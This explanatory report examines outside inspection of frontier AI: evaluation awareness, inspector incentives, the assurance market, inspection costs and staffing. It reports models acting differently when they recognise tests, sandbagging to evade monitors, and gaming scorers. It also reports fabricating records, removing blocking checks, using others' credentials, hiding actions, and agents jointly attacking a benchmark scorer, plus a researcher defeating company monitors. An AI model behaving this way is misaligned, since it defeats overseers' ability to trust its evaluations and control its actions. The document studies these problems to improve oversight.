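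The models' guesses about the purpose of the test seem to explain much of this. Models succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions, perhaps because they took the warning for a trick. Hsu and Arnesen caution that they could only roughly match the tests to real cases. But if they are right, an inspector can't correct for awareness by lowering every model's score by the same amount.

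Tests of dangerous capabilities have a related problem called sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly. Anthropic considers this possible in its 2026 risk report, and says that models may recognise tests more often than researchers can detect, according to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could underperform without being detected. This shows that an inspector might not notice sandbagging, but not that Astra does it unprompted, because OpenAI had asked for the behaviour.

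The obvious remedy is to make tests more realistic, but Infobae reports OpenAI's warning that a test which seems realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next. Even in simulations built from real conversations, inconsistent replies from simulated tools can reveal that the model is being tested. Another approach is to adjust a model's internal computations so that it behaves as it would with real users. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Hua and colleagues did this successfully with a model they had trained to behave differently in tests. An inspector would need access to the model's internals to try it.

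### Why buyers can't tell inspectors apart

Suppose two inspectors each report that they found no failures. One ran 300 independent tests, so the failure rate could be as high as 1%. The other ran 30,000, which lowers that limit to 0.01%. At $10 per test, the first inspector spent $3,000 and the second $300,000. A buyer who sees only the verdict has no reason to pay more for the second. Fewer tests will also find fewer faults, which gives a developer another reason to choose a lenient inspector.

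Publishing the number of tests would help, but an inspector can be lenient in many other ways. She could score cheating by the model in whichever way gives the most convenient result, leave faulty questions uncorrected, or ignore signs that the model recognised the test. None of this requires her to lie, and without agreed standards it might not count as bad practice.

According to NPR, several organisations have voluntarily adopted AEF-1, a set of minimum conditions for an evaluation. AEF-1 at least exposes some problems. SecureBio said in its AEF-1 disclosure that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five to test Astra before release, and SecureBio got four, after reducing the scope of its work. This shows that the test was rushed, but not how much a clean result would have shown.

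Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme for auditors and an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the US body that oversees the auditors of public companies. They also want findings to lapse automatically when their assumptions no longer hold, for example because the developer has changed the model. They recognise that auditing could otherwise become a box-ticking exercise.

Accreditation would be hard to do well while experts disagree about how to measure safety. Reporting standards are more realistic in the short term. They could require an inspector to state how many independent scenarios she used, what failure rate they can rule out, how she scored cheating, who checked the questions, and how often the model mentioned being tested. The standards could stay the same as the tests changed, and they would make it much easier to spot a careless inspection.

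### Finding faults and certifying safety

Some of the strongest doubts about testing come from people in the field. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that researchers haven't worked out how to evaluate even the simplest AI systems effectively, and that results are even less reliable for groups of interacting agents. Dan Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, wrote that "we are losing the ability to evaluate" models in situations where the models believe nobody is watching.

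Others reply that test results are still among the best evidence available, as Conrad Stosz of Transluce told NPR. Mallen thinks there is now fairly strong evidence that when current models game their tasks, they aren't pursuing a long-term goal. Tests also keep finding real faults. Infobae reports that OpenAI's automated auditors caught models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress, and fabricating records.

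Outside tests can reveal large differences between developers, too. Gray Swan, a start-up that says it funds its public assessments itself, measured how often models exploited gaps in a scoring system instead of doing the task. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*, the rate ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. A difference that large is useful to someone choosing an agent and to Google, which can work on the problem. The 0.8% is harder to interpret, because the model may behave differently when it doesn't suspect a test. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* notes that OpenAI's own tests found more signs of evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra.

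The reply is therefore right about finding faults but doesn't extend to certifying safety. Imagine 100 models, ten of which would misbehave in real use, and a test that catches every bad model that doesn't recognise it. If five of the bad models recognise the test and behave well, 95 models pass and about 5% of those are bad. If nine recognise it, 99 pass and about 9% are bad, so a buyer has learned almost nothing from a pass. In both cases, every model that fails is one the developer needs to fix. (In practice, Hsu and Arnesen's results suggest that some failures are artefacts of the test, so the developer should look for the same behaviour in real use.)

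An unusually clean result might be a bad sign. METR found it reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating and efforts to hide its misbehaviour were fairly obvious, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. If future models showed far fewer faults, METR might become more worried, because the models could have learned to avoid detection. Like Apollo, METR thinks a test before release can't settle whether they have without deep access to the company's internal systems.

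This is commercially awkward for inspectors, because many customers want a certificate, but the most defensible thing to sell them is a list of faults. An honest inspector may sometimes have to give no verdict. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the test. That was probably the right decision.

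## The size of the market and the cost of an inspection

The UK government estimates that what it calls the "AI assurance" market, which includes outside inspection but also much else, had 524 firms and £1.01 billion of gross value added (GVA) in 2024. GVA is the value of what firms produce minus the goods and services they buy in. The government thinks the market could exceed £18.8 billion by 2035. Little of this money pays for inspecting catastrophic hazards. The organisations that do that work are small, and in 2026 the best known of them lacked staff more than money.

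### What the British figures count

*Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024), from the UK's technology ministry, DSIT, divides the 524 firms into four groups. The 84 that specialise in assurance contribute about £0.36 billion of the GVA. Another 225 develop AI, 182 sell assurance alongside other services, and 33 use AI and do assurance in-house. The count excludes nonprofits and universities, so it would leave out a British nonprofit inspector like METR.

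AI developers are the largest group of suppliers, and the UK government says third-party firms make up a relatively small part of the market. Much of what suppliers sell is advice, training and help with procedures. The number of firms depends on the definition, since the government's 2025 roadmap gives a figure of 524 but also refers to 161 "UK-based assurance firms".

Buyers are mostly concerned with everyday risks. The specialist firms' main customers are in finance, life sciences and pharmaceuticals, and DSIT finds that most buyers want to protect their reputations. In its survey of businesses, 94% were familiar with compliance audits but only 35% with red-teaming, which is closer to what frontier inspectors do.

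None of these figures covers catastrophic hazards alone, but METR's fundraising gives a rough sense of scale. Its donors committed about $71 million in six months of 2026. That is at most about 7% of one year's GVA in the British market, since a pound is worth more than a dollar.

The government has published two forecasts. *Unlocking the growth potential of the UK's AI assurance market*, a summary by Frontier Economics, which produced the original estimates, says that GVA could reach £6.53 billion by 2035 if the market keeps growing as it did over the previous five years. This implies growth of about 18% a year. The 2025 roadmap gives the higher figure of £18.8 billion, if Britain addresses "barriers to widespread AI adoption". That would require growth of about 30% a year for 11 years from a base of £1.01 billion. The roadmap doesn't explain how the government reached this figure. The trade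 association techUK was still quoting it in 2026, in *One year on*.

The higher forecast exceeds the GVA of Britain's whole AI sector in 2024, which the UK government's *Artificial Intelligence sector study 2024* puts at £11.8 billion. This is less absurd than it sounds, because the sector had more than tripled in two years. If assurance stayed at about 9% of the sector's size, £18.8 billion would require an AI sector of about £220 billion, which also means growth of 30% a year. (The two studies may define firms differently, so the 9% is rough.)

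The forecast therefore depends largely on how widely companies will use AI, and wider use mainly raises demand for tests of everyday failures.

The British figures also can't be reliably scaled up to the rest of the world. DSIT finds that the UK market is larger relative to the economy than those of the United States, Germany and France, so scaling by national income would overstate the markets in those countries. Demand is uncertain even within Britain, where DSIT estimates that customers might spend between £1.08 billion and £5.05 billion more than suppliers currently earn.

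### Money and staff at the frontier inspectors

METR's $71 million is about five times its total contributions in 2024, which CNBC put at $13.6 million. Its annual income has probably grown by less than that, because donors may pay a commitment over several years. In October 2024, for example, the policy research organisation RAND announced that the Audacious Project had committed about $38 million to a joint project with METR (RAND, 2024). This was nearly three times METR's recorded contributions for the year, although RAND was to share the money.

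METR has raised $71 million, much more than it recently said it could use. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) said each of its three main lines of work could use about $5 million in 2026, or $15 million altogether. Before METR announced the $71 million, its chief executive, Beth Barnes, was already saying the problem was talent rather than money. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that METR had around 35 employees at the time and was advertising salaries of up to $503,000. The organization now has more employees, but fewer than 50. If 50 people cost $600,000 each a year, including overheads, the $71 million would last more than two years.

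Companies that measure models' usefulness have attracted more money. Vals AI raised $40 million in August 2026. LMArena (2026), which ranks models using feedback from millions of users, announced in January that it had raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.7 billion. It also said that customers' use of its paid service had reached an annual rate of more than $30 million less than four months after the service launched.

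Those two rounds total $190 million, more than two and a half times METR's commitments, as one would expect if buyers pay mainly for tests that benefit them.

### What one investigation cost

METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack is a rare case in which outsiders can estimate the cost of an inspection. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe how they carried it out in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of them work for METR, and the third, from Redwood Research, was under contract to it. They planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, because OpenAI invited them back twice, first to answer questions about how it had put the data together and then to give them a fuller set of records.

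METR took no fee, but it used about $400,000 worth of free credits that OpenAI gave it for running AI models. The staff probably cost much less. *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that AVERI, a think tank that promotes AI audits, wanted $13 million to cover 14 staff for two years, or about $464,000 per person per year. At that rate, three people working full time for the four weeks between the first visit and publication would cost about $107,000, bringing the cost of the whole investigation to about $500,000, roughly four-fifths of it for computing.

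The investigation found that about 1,200 agents had used an unsanctioned message board and about 700 had joined the attack. Hugging Face's investigators had thought the agent was looking for the benchmark's solutions, but Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how its automatic scorer worked. A full inspection would have cost more, because the team didn't examine earlier incidents in training, OpenAI's own investigation or its planned fixes.

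The computing bill was high because the team used AI agents to do most of the reading. It had about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, all extremely long, and more than 70,000 messages and files. If a person could read one transcript a day, reading them all would take more than five years of working days, and three people could have read 18 in the six days they spent at OpenAI.

TNW's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) identifies the reader as GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of which had taken part in the attack. The investigators couldn't rule out that the model "lied or deliberately presented a misleading picture". Greenblatt called the work a "slop-vestigation" because it relied so heavily on AI. TNW says the same company supplied the tool, was the subject of the investigation and funded it. This slightly overstates the problem, since OpenAI didn't pay METR's staff,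 but METR did depend on OpenAI in ways that could have affected the result.

The company under investigation can limit how much of the record anybody reads by restricting the team's computing credits or how quickly it can use them. OpenAI was generous with credits and let the team use them unusually quickly. A less helpful developer could hand over every transcript but pay for only a tenth of the computing, and still truthfully say it had withheld nothing.

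The other danger is that the AI reader may share the blind spots of the agents it is reading about. If GPT-5.6 Sol treats some kind of trick as normal, it may not flag the trick when another copy of the model uses it, even if it reports honestly. The record also contained some deliberate falsehoods, because agents had disguised some of their actions, on a small scale, in roughly 7% of the transcripts the team evaluated.

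Inspectors can check an AI reader by rereading a random sample of transcripts themselves. If the reader misreports 5% of transcripts, a sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of including at least one misreported transcript. If it misreports only 1%, the chance falls to about 45%, and that 1% could include the most damaging transcripts. A second model from another company might catch mistakes the first one misses, but OpenAI would have to run its agents' raw reasoning through a rival's model. Running a model with public weights on OpenAI's own computers would avoid this, although that model might read transcripts less accurately. A pooled fund could pay for the computing, but it wouldn't make the reader more reliable.

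### How many inspectors would be enough

Apollo's pilot uses six people to examine one class of risk at OpenAI. Six METR researchers also have employee-level access at Anthropic, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Six companies signed the White House Accord, according to the same article: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Keeping a team of six at each company all year would take 36 people.

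The estimate of 36 people is rough. Nvidia might need fewer inspectors because it mainly sells chips, while developers that didn't sign the accord would need some too. More importantly, 36 people would cover only one class of risk. A separate team for each of the four hazards that Anthropic prioritises would bring the total to 144. At AVERI's cost per person, that would come to about $67 million a year before computing, slightly less than METR raised in six months.

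Finding 144 suitable people would be much harder than finding the money. METR's staff of fewer than 50 includes people who work on policy and operations, and some of its researchers develop new tests instead of inspecting companies. Conflict-of-interest rules reduce the supply further. Anthropic sensibly bars evaluators from holding its shares, but many people with the right skills learned them at a developer that paid them partly in shares.

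Regular visits would need fewer people than permanent teams. If a team of six spent two months at each of the six companies twice a year, the work would take 144 person-months, or 12 people working all year. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes one result of a visit like this. A METR researcher who worked inside Anthropic for some weeks, playing the part of a misbehaving AI model, disabled or fooled the company's existing monitors with modest effort. (The monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes, much as a developer can monitor a model's reasoning.)

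METR thinks periodic assessments of whole companies are more promising than assessing each model when it goes on sale. With two visits a year, though, each company would have no inspectors on site for eight months of the year, and an incident could still require an urgent investigation. OpenAI alone had disclosed 27 incidents by November. If investigating each one took as much work as the Hugging Face investigation, all 27 would occupy about seven people for a year, although most were probably much smaller.

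### Pay, clearances and accidents

Inspectors compete for staff with the companies they inspect. Kahn reports that developers often lure qualified people away with lucrative offers. METR's salaries suggest that a well-funded nonprofit can compete for some of them, but a smaller one might not be able to. Higher pay also does little to increase the total supply of qualified people in the short run if inspectors mostly hire from one another.

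Training more people would help, but there is no standard way to do it. The UK government found that assurance firms train auditors themselves because outside courses are expensive and have little practical use. According to techUK's *DSIT's AI assurance roadmap takes its next step*, the field has no agreed list of the skills an assurance worker needs and no professional body. The government has set aside £11 million for new assurance methods. This funding may produce better tools but is less likely to produce many inspectors.

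Miles Brundage, who founded AVERI, suggests forming "dream teams" from audit firms, cybersecurity companies, safety nonprofits and universities, which is more practical than looking for people who can do everything. Some of the roughly 12,500 people who work in the UK's assurance market could probably check a developer's records and interview its staff while specialists tested the models. The number of firms can also grow quickly. DSIT counted 84 specialist assurance companies in 2024, up from 17 in a government study the year before, though a more thorough search may explain part of the increase. But it is probably easier to start a firm that advises banks than one that can test a frontier model for scheming.

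Security clearance is another obstacle for inspectors who need classified information about weapons or hacking. Governments usually require a background check and often citizenship, which excludes many foreign researchers. Clearance also takes time. If an inspector wins a one-year contract and its staff wait nine months to be cleared, they can use the classified material for only three. Governments could help by clearing a pool of inspectors in advance. *Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security* (Knack, Shute and Ashurst, 2026) finds that several factors limit both the supply of assurance services and the demand for them.

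An inspector also has to consider the risk that a test harms somebody, as when models in Irregular's tests broke into real companies. Suppose a small firm earns $5 million a year and has a 1% chance each year of causing an accident that costs outsiders $50 million. The expected cost is $500,000 a year, a tenth of its income, and an accident would bankrupt it. Insurance might help, but many insurers are excluding AI from their policies. The developer could promise to pay for any damage, but that would make the inspector more dependent on the developer.

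This risk favours large firms such as Accenture, which can survive an expensive mistake but are more likely to have other business with developers. A small inspector can reduce its risk by agreeing in writing, before the test, who must keep the models off the real internet and who pays if they get out. OpenAI and Irregular's misunderstanding about the internet connection shows why the agreement needs to be specific.

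### How far automation can help

AI can already do some of an inspector's work, such as running tests and sorting through logs. METR has released Hawk, its software for running large numbers of evaluations, and at least one government unit uses it. A new inspector can use tools like this instead of building its own.

Judgement is harder to automate. In its early 2026 study of four developers, METR found that agents could complete long software projects when progress was easy to check, but were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an adversary. An inspector needs these skills to guess what a company might leave out of its records or how a model might hide its behaviour. Newer models may have improved, but an inspector who relies on them will need some way to check their judgement.

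That checking reduces the time she saves. Suppose an inspector spends 80% of her time running tests and reading records, and AI makes this part ten times faster. An inspection would take 28% as long, so she could do about three and a half times as many. But if checking the AI's work takes 20% of the original inspection time, each inspection takes 48% as long, and she can do only about twice as many. The earlier estimate of 144 inspectors would fall to about 70, which is still more than METR's entire staff. The estimate could rise again, because developers use AI too, and their agents are producing more activity to inspect.
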